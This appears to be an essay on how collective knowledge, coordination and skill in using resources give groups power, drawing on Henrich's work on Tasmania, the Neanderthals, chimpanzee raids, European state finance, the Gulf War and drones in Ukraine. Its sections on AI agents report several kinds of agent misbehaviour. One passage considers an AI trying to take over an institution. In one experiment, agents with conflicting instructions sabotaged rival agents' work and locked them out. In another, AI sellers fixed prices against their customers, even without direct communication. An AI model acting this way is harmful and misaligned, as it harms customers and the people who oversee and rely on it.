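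Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both the facts and the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make. If they are right, Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich's longer list includes tools that Tasmanians may never have had, and nobody had measured α or β for any of them. Without those measurements, it is too easy to decide afterwards that whatever disappeared must have been hard to learn.

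### Does population size matter elsewhere?

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people copy the best performer. In small societies children learn mostly from their parents, and in simulations where everyone does so, the link between population size and skill disappears. Henrich had modelled people who copy their parents some of the time and the best performer the rest of the time, which slows the change but doesn't move the threshold. Both results can be true, so the dispute is over whether real foragers sought out experts often enough for population size to affect skill.

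Field studies have produced mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, such as the risk of food running out. Two supported an effect of population, including one by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, which found that among ten fishing and farming societies in Oceania, the larger ones had more complex toolkits. The other six studies found no such link, and in four of them only environmental risk predicted how complex the tools were. Larger societies also have more specialists, who get more practice, and this could explain the two positive results instead.

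Henrich, Boyd, Kline and six others published a reply in *Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2016). Two of them, Derex and Mesoudi, later reviewed the whole debate in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*. They argue that the negative studies counted the wrong thing. The model concerns the number of people who share knowledge, and a band of 200 that trades with its neighbours belongs to a much larger pool. Some of the negative studies also used the same data, so they are not independent tests. These points are fair, but they make the theory harder to refute, because hardly anyone can measure who learned from whom in the distant past.

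Researchers can control that in a laboratory. Maxime Derex and co-authors showed people in groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. In larger groups, the tools got worse less often and improved more often. By 2020 five experiments had found benefits from larger groups. Another experiment found no such benefit. People made paper aeroplanes after watching one, two or four earlier participants, and the planes improved only for those who had watched one. But they had to divide their time among everyone they watched, whereas the learners in Henrich's model choose the best person to copy.

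The experiments make the mechanism credible for easy tasks in groups of up to 16 people. A study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, cited by Henrich and Muthukrishna, offers some support in larger populations. It found more inventions per person in counties with more people, although patents and prehistoric tools may have little in common. Population size probably influences how much a society knows, but the evidence does not show that it is the main influence, and Tasmania is a weaker example than its fame suggests.

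### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into their territory. Henrich suggests that modern humans may have been less able as individuals but had a larger collective brain, since DNA indicates that Neanderthals lived in very small groups. If so, shared knowledge mattered more than individual intelligence. The evidence that Neanderthals were smarter is weak, however. Their brains were at least as large as ours, but Henrich told Patel that brain size and IQ correlate at only about 0.24 among living people.

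Superior knowledge is also only one of many possible causes. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, sort the explanations into four groups, which can overlap. Demographic explanations depend on the Neanderthals' small numbers. Vaesen, who led the critique of Henrich's model, suggested with other co-authors that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and runs of bad luck could have wiped out the Neanderthals without any help from modern humans. Environmental explanations involve swings in climate or new diseases. In competition explanations, modern humans hunted better, ate a wider range of food, or had better minds or social organisation. In admixture explanations, the two populations interbred until the smaller one was absorbed into the larger.

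Amadei and colleagues model this last process with no advantage on either side. In each round, a few modern humans join a Neanderthal group and replace a fraction χ of its breeding members. After j rounds, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool is

(1 − χ)^j

If newcomers make up one-fifteenth of the group in each round, half of the Neanderthal gene variants are gone after ten rounds and 99.5 per cent after 77. At one round per century, 77 rounds take 7,700 years. Across a range of assumptions, newcomers making up 0.8 to 8 per cent per round could complete the replacement in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

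The model shows that one group can replace another without being superior, but there is evidence that this is not the full explanation. A Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia, who lived about 40,000 years ago, had only about 2 per cent modern human ancestry, less than a Siberian Neanderthal who lived some 80,000 years earlier. If dilution had been steady, the later Neanderthal should have had more. Amadei and colleagues suggest that barriers kept some groups apart. They also assume that modern humans far outnumbered Neanderthals, a difference that better tools or wider alliances could explain.

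Archaeological dates are evidence against a swift conquest of the Neanderthals by modern humans. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues, 2023) divided Europe into 16 regions and estimated when the types of tool associated with each population began and ended. In four regions the Neanderthal tools stopped before the modern human ones appeared. Plant growth there was on average 27 per cent lower than in the regions where the two types overlapped, and it fluctuated more. In the lower Danube basin, which was rich in plants and game, they overlapped for at least 4,800 years. The dates have wide margins of error, and tools are an imperfect guide to who made them. Still, if modern humans had had an overwhelming advantage, they probably would not have needed thousands of years to displace the Neanderthals from the richest land.

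Better knowledge is still a reasonable guess about why modern humans became so numerous and spread so far. Some researchers think modern humans had bows and arrows, and Henrich suspects a combination of tools and institutions, though he concedes, "We definitely don't know exactly what it was." Nobody has yet separated the effect of knowledge from the effect of population size, and in Henrich's theory each increases the other.

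### When knowledge gives power over others

The Inuit expansion from northern Alaska to Greenland is a clearer case. Another people, the Dorset, already occupied the land. According to Henrich, the Inuit had bows, dog sleds, whaling boats and customs that kept distant groups in touch, and they eventually exterminated the Dorset. The Dorset had probably once had better technology, but they spread out, their languages drifted apart, and they began to lose skills.

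A family that could prepare cassava safely had healthier children, and its neighbours could copy the recipe without taking anything from it. But the Inuit and the Dorset wanted the same hunting grounds, so whatever helped one group use them harmed the other. So knowledge brings power over others mainly when two groups want the same thing and only one of them has the knowledge.

Such a gap often closes, because people borrow their rivals' tools or learn from migrants. It lasts longer when the knowledge is hard to copy. A Dorset hunter might have made a bow after seeing one, but the Inuit advantage also came from trained dogs, boats and alliances, which worked only in combination. Social knowledge may be even harder to copy. About 6,000 years ago, a population from northern Australia began to spread over seven-eighths of the continent, and Henrich links its success to new marriage rules and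 to rituals that brought many communities together for months.

In Henrich's model, however, skills that are hard to copy are also the easiest to lose. A large α keeps outsiders from catching up, but it also means that the group needs more learners to maintain the skill. A group that lets too few people learn a difficult craft may therefore lose it.

### What AI systems inherit, and what they may lack

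Developers train large language models on a great deal of what people have written, so these systems start with much of the knowledge that took humans thousands of years to build. Patel imagines future systems with the equivalent of a doctorate in every field, next to which humanity would resemble the isolated Tasmanians. People can read most of the same texts, so the systems' advantage is in combining knowledge that is spread across many people. This advantage could be considerable because, as Henrich and Muthukrishna note, most inventions recombine existing ideas.

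Texts leave out most tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot put into words. Researchers who questioned Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania found that the men understood some of the mechanics of their bows but did not know that the compression of the wood matters, and couldn't say how a different wood would behave. A manual based on their explanations would omit things they got right every time. Much of hunting must be learned through long practice. Men run fastest in their early twenties, but the best hunters in the societies anthropologists have studied are between 36 and 40. Tacit knowledge also makes modern firms hard to copy. Patel observes that someone who runs a company doesn't know how to imitate SpaceX, because it is unclear which parts of its culture make it work.

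How much this holds AI systems back depends on the task. Programming consists of text, and a computer can test the result at once, so a system can practise and learn skills that nobody wrote down. Running a chemical plant or a government ministry requires local knowledge that people rarely record, and mistakes there have serious consequences. An AI system that tried to take over such an institution might be like the stranded explorers, well equipped but ignorant of things that every local knows. It could learn these things if people gave it years of access to their work, which many organisations have commercial reasons to do.

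AI systems can share what they learn far more completely than people can. At 18, a hunter still cannot feed himself, and every new hunter has to start from the beginning. Developers can copy a trained system exactly, which in Henrich's model makes both α and β zero. Skill then cannot decay, however few copies there are, but it improves only through new experience. Developers can train one successor on the experience of thousands of copies, whereas no human apprentice can absorb what thousands of masters have learned.

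This sharing has limits. Other copies can learn what one copy works out during a task only if someone saves it as notes or training data, and notes lose detail just as human instructions do. Systems with different designs cannot exchange their internal settings directly, so they have to learn from each other's output. Rival companies also have reasons to keep their systems' experience secret, so AI systems may form several collective brains instead of one.

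Sharing everything might even slow discovery. Derex and Mesoudi describe an experiment in which highly connected groups settled on similar solutions and innovated more slowly than less connected ones. In models that include both the loss of old skills and the combining of different ones, progress is fastest at intermediate levels of contact. Henrich worries that AI systems could have a similar problem, since many human innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings. Patel suggests running many different versions and copying whichever works best, and Henrich agrees that this variety could help.

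He is less sure that AI systems would discover new institutions. He argues that the medieval Church's rules on marriage broke up Europe's large kin groups and transformed its societies, and he doubts that an AI would have thought of those rules. Their value became clear through their effects on whole societies over centuries. AI systems could pass on the results of such an experiment almost instantly, but the experiment would still take as long as people take to marry and raise children.

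## Coordination in large groups

Henrich links the spread of one population across Australia to marriage rules and rituals. These customs brought many communities together, though they did not make anyone a better hunter. People who can act together often overpower people who can't, even when both sides have the same brains and weapons.

Coordination means that many agents fit their actions together towards a common end. It does not require a leader. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the examples of a jazz band improvising and a school of fish avoiding a predator. Coordination also differs from cooperation, in which people help one another for a shared benefit. Neighbours who lend each other tools are cooperating, but they don't need to coordinate much. Galley slaves coordinate when they row in time, though they don't benefit from it.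 A group can also be large without being coordinated. The crowd in a railway station may outnumber an infantry company, but it can't act as a group.

### Why groups fail to act together

In the invented village of East, 100 people harvest 16 sacks of grain each. Suppose that raiders would steal 5 sacks from every villager, or 500 in all. If everyone gives 2 sacks to pay for guards, the guards stop all the theft, so each gift saves the village 5 sacks. But that saving is spread over 100 people, and the giver gets back only 0.05 of a sack. One villager's final stock of grain depends on what the others do:

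| | The other 99 give | The other 99 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| This villager gives | 14 | 9.05 |
| This villager refuses | 15.95 | 11 |

Each villager has 14 sacks if everyone gives toward guards and 11 if nobody does. But whatever the others do, a villager who refuses keeps 1.95 more sacks than if he gave. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Being clever does not solve it, because the villagers may all understand exactly what they need and still have no guards.

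Kinship can solve this problem in small groups. Natural selection favours helping relatives in proportion to the genes they share through recent descent, which is a half for full siblings and an eighth for first cousins. One gift saves the other 99 villagers 4.95 sacks between them. This would count as about 2.5 sacks if they were all the giver's full siblings, which is more than the giver loses, but only about 0.6 if they were all first cousins. Nobody has thousands of siblings, so large human groups need another solution.

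A fine of 2 sacks for refusing would be enough. A villager who refused while the others gave would then have 13.95 sacks, compared with 14 for giving. But somebody has to take the fine from an angry neighbour, and everyone would prefer that someone else did it. Norms make punishment easier, because people can punish a shirker just by declining to trade with them or marry into their family. A commander can assign the job to a particular person, and taxes can pay that person. Command and taxation can work for millions of people, but they also create a new danger, since whoever commands the guards can rob the village.

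### The Ngogo chimpanzees

Chimpanzees also fight in groups, and the Ngogo chimpanzees of Uganda's Kibale National Park gained territory and more surviving offspring by doing so. Between 1998 and 2008 they killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 they moved into that area, which enlarged their territory by 22 per cent. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared the three years before the expansion with three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 per cent to 8 per cent. A female who lived to 50 could expect 2.2 of her offspring to reach the age of three at the earlier rates, and 7.4 at the later rates.

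Both sides were chimpanzees, so a difference in intelligence or technology is an unlikely explanation. Coordination is harder to separate from numbers, because the Ngogo community was extremely large, with 154 members in early 2010. The attackers, nearly all males, also had a collective action problem. Ngogo males fathered all the community's infants, but a male who stayed at home would have shared in the new territory without risking injury. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* puts death rates from fighting between groups at 69 to 287 per 100,000 chimpanzees a year, comparable with those in small human societies. Attacking in a large party reduces the danger to each attacker, and so the temptation to stay at home.

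The study covers one community before and after one event, without comparing it to a similar community that didn't expand. Wood and colleagues checked whether more abundant fruit could explain the baby boom, and found no more trees in fruit after the expansion than before. Disease, weather or luck could still have contributed. The sample is also small. Infants' risk of death was an estimated 5.7 times higher before the expansion, but the data are consistent with anything from 1.5 to 21.5 times.

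The community later split into a Western and a Central group despite its success against outsiders. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* describes how the two groups turned on each other.

### How the weak restrain the strong

Coordination can also protect people from domination. Most known hunter-gatherer bands have no chief who can give orders. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, according to a review in American Scientist, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that these bands contain would-be dominators like any other group, but that everybody else watches them and acts together to keep them in check. Boehm calls this a "reverse dominance hierarchy". Other great apes sometimes form coalitions against a dominant animal, but *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* reports that these are usually small and short-lived.

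Boehm thinks the change began several hundred thousand years ago, when bullied males started to band together and kill the most aggressive male in their group. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* argues that an alliance that could safely kill the strongest member could kill anyone else, so cheats and troublemakers would have been in danger as well as bullies. Following the group's norms would have protected people, and over many generations natural selection would have favoured those inclined to follow them. If this is right, the threat of execution helped to solve many other collective action problems too.

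Executions have occurred in every kind of society, from small bands to states. The primatologist Richard Wrangham, who developed the hypothesis further, concedes in a passage quoted by *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* that it is impossible to quantify how common they were in the distant past. The evidence from living foragers is better, and shows people overcoming a rival stronger than any of them with no advantage except that they act together.

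People who plot against a bully must be able to talk without being overheard by the bully and know whom to trust, and the bully must be vulnerable at some point. Gossip builds trust, but it takes time. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* puts the limit on group size at about 150 people, beyond which rival coalitions form and chiefs often reappear. The limit is not absolute, since the Iroquois Confederation and the tribes of eighteenth-century Montenegro were larger and still kept an egalitarian ethos. Equality might also extend only to men. According to *Early Humans’ Egalitarian Politics*, women's status among hunter-gatherers ranges from near equality to severe subordination, and the men who united against a bully could also unite against women.

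Rulers can prevent such alliances by keeping their subjects divided. Invaders can exploit existing divisions, as the Spanish did when they recruited native allies in the Americas.

### Taxes and victory in war

States coordinate mainly through command and taxation, and their tax records roughly measure how well they did so. England's taxes per person rose from 1.5 days' urban wages in 1500 to 15.5 in the 1780s, while the Ottoman Empire's fell slightly, from 1.7 to 1.5. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) explains why a divided country may collect so little. If each local lord taxes the trade that passes through his land, the combined taxes can be so high that people stop trading. The lords would all collect more if they agreed on a lower rate, but each gains by charging more than his share.

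Poland's assembly of nobles had to agree unanimously, which blocked reform. The Polish state had half of England's revenue in 1500 but only a twentieth by 1780, and its neighbours eventually divided up the whole country.

Gennaioli and Voth studied 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 to find out when money began to decide wars. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger lead in revenue did not help. After 1650, it won more often than it lost, and a bigger lead improved its chances. They attribute the change to new ways of fighting. Cannon could destroy medieval walls, so states built very expensive fortresses that could withstand them, and rulers began to keep trained armies and navies in peacetime.

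A larger population had no consistent effect on who won, which is good evidence that a large population is of little use to a state that can't organise it. The turning point in 1650 is less certain, because only 38 of the earlier battles had enough data for the main statistical test, compared with 215 of the later ones. The estimated effect of revenue was 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 afterwards, but the first estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or one as large as the second. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the richer side's lead raised its chance of winning modestly, from 54.5 to 62.8 per cent, and some of that gain may reflect wealth rather than organisation.

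Cox and Dincecco's *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess* examines whether credible budgets help states fund wars. A ruler who asks for money to fight a war may spend it on a palace, so taxpayers and lenders hold back even when they want to win. A credible budget reduces this fear because parliament passes it as a law for a fixed term, usually a year, and can audit the spending. All ten European states in the sample introduced such budgets before the First World War. Having one was associated with an increase of 36 to 44 per cent in wartime spending per person, relative to peacetime.

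Coalitions with credible budgets won 79 per cent of their wars against opponents without them, excluding draws, and 73 per cent of those fought in Europe. After adjusting for each side's soldiers and weapons, Cox and Dincecco estimate that a credible budget would raise a side's chance of winning an otherwise even war from 50 to nearly 80 per cent. Credible budgets helped because a fairly small elite could trust the government with its money. Giving more people the vote made no detectable difference.

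The figure of 79 per cent reflects good judgement about when to fight as well as strength in fighting. Governments with credible budgets chose their wars more prudently, and rulers without such budgets learned not to fight governments that had them.

### Did organisation cause victory, or victory organisation?

Winning a war can also make a state better organised. Prussia more than doubled the taxes from Silesia after conquering it from Austria in 1740. Frederick the Great later extracted enough from occupied territory to cover a third to a half of Prussia's costs in the Seven Years War. Gennaioli and Voth use revenue figures from the nearest available date, which may be after the battle, so in some cases the victory could have produced the revenue. They say they are testing whether the data fit their theory and do not claim to have isolated a cause.

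Fear of defeat had a similar effect. In *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution*, Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025) followed 101 European territories and found that pressure from foreign wars led most of them to reform their finances. War produced more than one kind of effective organisation, as the majority moved towards rule by a monarch who controlled taxes and spending, and a minority towards control by parliament.

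A much longer record helps to show which came first. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used Seshat, a database of 373 societies from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured each society's size, its levels of hierarchy and the sophistication of its government, and tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. In simplified form, the method predicts a society's complexity X one century ahead from its present complexity and the possible causes Y and Z:

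X(t + 1) = f(X(t), Y(t), Z(t))

If Y improves the prediction even though the formula already includes X, Y probably contributed to the change, or at least came before it. The two kinds of cause that consistently passed this test were agriculture (both its productivity and how long a society had practised it) and warfare. Turchin and colleagues measured warfare by the variety of weapons and defences in use, and above all by the spread of iron and cavalry. Irrigation, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing had no consistent effect.

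Farming produced the surplus that could feed officials and soldiers, and dangerous neighbours made it risky to remain small or disorganised. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues found that a state's size and quality of government played no major role in the development of military technology, which gives little support to the opposite explanation, that large states invented better weapons. However, this isn't an independent check, because both studies come from overlapping teams and rely on Seshat. A time step of a century is also coarse, and something else could have caused both better weapons and larger states.

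Threats did not always produce the organisation that a society needed. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that many societies shrank because they never developed institutions able to control a larger area. Coordination and conquest probably reinforced each other, so the share of wars that organised states won overstates what organisation alone would have achieved.

### Groups of AI agents

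Research on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, has mostly examined whether a group can outdo its best member. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, use this as their definition of collective intelligence:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

Here fᵢ is what agent i achieves alone, g is what the group achieves, and I is how its members interact. Adding agents does not help unless they pay attention to one another.

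AI agents mostly don't coordinate on MoltBook, a social network with over two million of them. Li and colleagues posted three kinds of task there without telling anyone that it was a test.

| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | 0.14% of discussions reached the right answer |
| Easy sums, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
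| Counting in turn | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were right |

Two of the models commonly used by MoltBook agents answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent of the exam questions when working alone. The agents could usually do the sums if they tried, so the main problem was that few took part. Nobody had told them to help, and they gained nothing by helping, like the villagers of East. The experiment is weak evidence of what agents can do when someone gives them a common task.

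In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four different AI models discussed questions from five standard tests for four rounds and then voted. The teams scored between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent below their best member, even when they knew which member was the expert. At the largest shortfall, a team whose best member scored 80 would score 47. In earlier experiments, human teams generally matched their expert once they knew who it was. The AI agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. The tendency to compromise also meant that one member instructed to sabotage the team did very little damage.

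Discussion can still improve a group's answers. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of AI agents and found that exchanging messages made them more accurate on mathematics questions, because agents with the right answer had the most influence. This is consistent with the result on teams, since a group can improve through discussion and still fall short of its best member.

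Newer models seem to be better at sharing what they know. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and each agent also held information that the others lacked. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Each group consisted of copies of one model, which can have their own problems, such as all making the same mistake at once. But the wide gap between models suggests that the poor results of older mixed teams, whose most advanced members were models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, may soon be out of date.

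Developers can also impose coordination on AI agents by assigning roles and deciding who reports to whom, much as commanders do with people. But Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that groups of agents typically process 3 to 10 times as much text as a single agent doing equivalent work, because they have to repeat background information and pass messages.

Agents with conflicting instructions often fight. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon began to sabotage their rivals' work. With older models, most of these conflicts either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. People settle many such disputes through courts and reputations, which AI agents mostly lack.

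In the experiment that comes closest to showing power over others, Anthropic set up markets with three to eight AI sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Sellers that could exchange private messages agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Removing a communication channel is therefore not enough to stop agents from coordinating against their customers.

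Jørgensen and colleagues would count a group as a single agent if we can predict what it does by treating it as one agent with its own goal. By that standard, sellers who fix prices together might count as one monopolist, even though each seller pursues only its own profit.

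## Skill in using resources: evidence from battles and firms

Groups that act together still need resources. Gennaioli and Voth found that after 1650 European states won more battles than they lost against states with less revenue, but rich armies have also done badly against poor ones. In 2015 Saudi Arabia mobilised 150,000 troops and 170 strike aircraft against the Houthis, a Yemeni militia with about 30,000 fighters and no air force, and expected to win within weeks. Ten years later the Houthis effectively governed northern Yemen, as Plithides describes in *Why Energy-Dependent States Lose Wars* (2025). Cases like this suggest that skill in using resources can make up for having fewer of them, up to a point.

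### Three explanations of victory

The political scientist Stephen Biddle sorts theories of victory in battle into three groups, which the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises. In the first group, the side with more soldiers, factories or money wins. One well-known example is the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender. In the second, technology decides the outcome, either because the weapons of the time favour attackers or defenders in general, or because one side has better weapons. In the third, the outcome depends on force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons. Biddle found all three plausible but none proven. Nobody had found good evidence for the three-to-one rule, and forecasts based on force employment had a poor record too.

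The three causes are hard to separate, because a weapon's value depends on how well both sides fight. War on the Rocks quotes the historian Jeremy Black's view that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". On this account, mounted knights dominated the Middle Ages because the Roman institutions that had produced disciplined foot soldiers had collapsed, not because cavalry was the superior technology.

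### The modern system

Biddle, in *Military Power*, argues that force employment has mattered more and more since 1900. By 1914 machine guns and artillery could destroy any large body of soldiers that crossed open ground. By 1918 armies had found a way to keep attacking under such fire, which Biddle calls the modern system. It has five main parts:

1. Soldiers use cover, such as earth that stops bullets, and conceal themselves from view.
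2. They spread out, so that one shell can't kill many of them.
3. While some of them move, others fire at the enemy to keep the enemy's heads down. Soldiers call this suppressive fire.
4. Small units choose their own routes and moments to advance, because no general can see every ditch.
5. Infantry, tanks, artillery and engineers protect one another. Tanks destroy the machine guns that would stop the infantry, for instance, and infantry deal with hidden soldiers who could hit a tank from behind.

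Commanders apply similar ideas on a larger scale. They arrange their defences many kilometres deep, keep reserves, and concentrate their forces only where they mean to attack.

These skills become more valuable as weapons become deadlier. A gun that can hit targets at 3,000 metres instead of 500 endangers many more vehicles in the open, but hardly any more well-hidden ones. Better weapons therefore widen the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and those that haven't. Biddle expects better weapons to make much less difference when both sides have mastered it.

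Many armies never do, and lack of money is only one reason. Small units can't act independently unless junior officers take the initiative and talk to one another, which a ruler who fears a coup wants to prevent. *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (Biddle and Long, 2004) lists the usual precautions: rulers purge officers, move commanders around, restrict communication between units and promote people for loyalty. These precautions can keep a ruler in power while making the army worse at fighting foreign enemies.

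### The Gulf War

In early 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in less than six weeks. It used 795,000 troops and lost 240 of them, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, also a one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high. The most accurate forecast of coalition deaths published before the war was about three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

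In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle argues that no single one of the usual explanations can account for such low losses. Bombing destroyed many Iraqi tanks, but at least 600 survived and fought back, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Better tanks can't fully explain it either, because the US Marines mostly used a 1960s model and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. And in exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with modern tanks nearly always lost to a highly practised American team playing an enemy with Soviet-designed tanks. Skill alone isn't enough either, since Israel probably had as large an advantage in skill in 1967 without losses this low.

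Biddle's own explanation is that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, made mistakes that would have hurt any army but were catastrophic against the latest weapons. They piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat desert, and American crews saw their shells pass right through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming.

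Both mistakes mattered in the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February an American cavalry regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. One American troop, with nine tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Researchers later reconstructed the battle minute by minute in a computer simulation, then reran it with different equipment and different mistakes.

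| American force | Iraqi defence | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions, no warning (as in the real battle) | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Good positions, no warning | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions, warning | about 2 |
| As in the real battle | Good positions, warning | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, warning | 39 |
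| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Strung-out formation | Poor positions, no warning | over 25 |

American tanks had thermal sights, which detect heat, so their gunners could see through the sandstorm when Iraqi gunners could not. This helped only when the Iraqi tanks were exposed. In the simulation, Iraqi tanks in well-dug positions stayed below ground level until their own crews spotted a target, so the fighting began at short range and the better sights were of little use. Control of the air helped indirectly. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles, and many seem to have mistaken the first tank shells for another air raid. They would have been in their vehicles if they had been warned of the tank attack.

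American technology and Iraqi mistakes together saved more American vehicles than the sum of what each would have saved alone. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles. Suppose it would have lost all of them without thermal sights, control of the air or Iraqi mistakes. The technology alone would then have saved about 18, since the Americans still lost almost 50 when the Iraqis made neither mistake. The Iraqi mistakes alone would have saved 28. The sum is 46, but the two advantages together saved 66. If the Americans would have lost fewer than 68 vehicles without either advantage, the separate contributions would be smaller still.

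These results depend on the program's assumptions. The simulated Iraqis also fought as well as Americans, apart from the mistakes the researchers gave them. The run with almost 50 losses therefore simulates a highly skilled force using Iraqi equipment against the Americans, which is a much bigger change than some extra digging and a radio message.

### Would one advantage have been enough?

Daryl Press, another political scientist, thinks either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough by itself to produce the outcome. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle responds to Press's evidence from two battles. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older weapons beat off an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which Press takes as proof that skill was sufficient. Biddle replies that the Marines were mostly defending, whereas in most of its ground battles the Coalition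 attacked prepared positions, which is harder and more dangerous.

Press's other example is Wadi Al Batin, where American tanks won at close range, supposedly because Iraqi shells could not get through their armour. Biddle points out that the Iraqis hardly ever hit them. At least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between four and 11 hits in total at point-blank range. Those few hits still knocked out four of the most modern American tanks through the thinner armour at the sides and rear, so a more skilful enemy could presumably have destroyed many more.

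Biddle's argument about these two battles is more convincing, but he and Press are partly explaining different things. Biddle wants to know why so few Coalition soldiers died, and Press why the victory was so one-sided. Biddle agrees that the Coalition's victory surprised nobody. The Coalition was richer, better armed and better trained, so we can't tell from this war whether skill would have beaten wealth. But the war does show that skill can greatly reduce the number of soldiers the winner loses, and the losses a state expects affect whether it fights at all. Before the war, the debate in Congress was largely about how many Americans would die.

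### Drones in Ukraine

Biddle predicted in 1996 that new weapons would change little between equally skilled armies. The war in Ukraine is a hard test of that prediction. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's forces and inflict over 80 per cent of Russian casualties. He thinks this amounts to a revolution, because established ways of fighting no longer produce the results armies expect.

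A 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution describes a zone 20 to 50 kilometres deep where drones make it suicidal to mass armour. Fewer than 200 soldiers typically hold a square kilometre of the front, and only 10 to 30 of them are infantry on the line. They survive by hiding and spreading out, much as Biddle's theory suggests. Attacking has changed more, because it has become extremely difficult for tanks, infantry and artillery to break through together, as the Germans did in France in 1940. Armies had relied on such breakthroughs since the Second World War.

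Zagorodnyuk attributes the drones' success more to skill in using them than to their quality. Many are simple machines made from commercial parts, but Ukrainian units use them in huge numbers, share the information they collect, and work with manufacturers to modify them as the enemy adapts. This skill still depends on a large industry, and Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025. The Irregular Warfare Center notes that Russia was slower to develop and use small drones but has since adapted, and Zagorodnyuk says Russia is now ahead in some areas.

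### Do richer countries fight better?

A few well-known wars can't show how much skill usually matters, so researchers have also compared large numbers of battles. Biddle and Long studied 381 battles fought since 1900, of which 223 had enough data for their main test. They measured how well each side fought by dividing the attacker's casualties by the defender's. The relative number of troops made no detectable difference to this ratio. Troop numbers, democracy and the number of tanks, aircraft and guns together explained only 4 per cent of its variation. Adding education, recent coups and culture raised this to 42 per cent.

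Most of that improvement came from culture, which they measured crudely by each country's main religion. When they left culture out, the figure fell to 8 per cent and education no longer had a clear effect. The two strongest cultural results came from the United States fighting Japan and North Korea, and from Israel fighting its Arab enemies. Biddle and Long acknowledge that anything else that set these countries apart could have produced the same pattern.

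The political scientist Michael Beckley suspected that the missing factor was economic development. He added income per person to the same data and found that the more developed side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. The effects of education and those two cultural differences then became too weak to detect. Democracy seemed to make armies slightly worse, as in Biddle and Long's full analysis, and countries with more coups still fought badly. He got a similar result when he replaced income with energy use or steel production per person, and when he looked at whole wars between two countries instead of battles.

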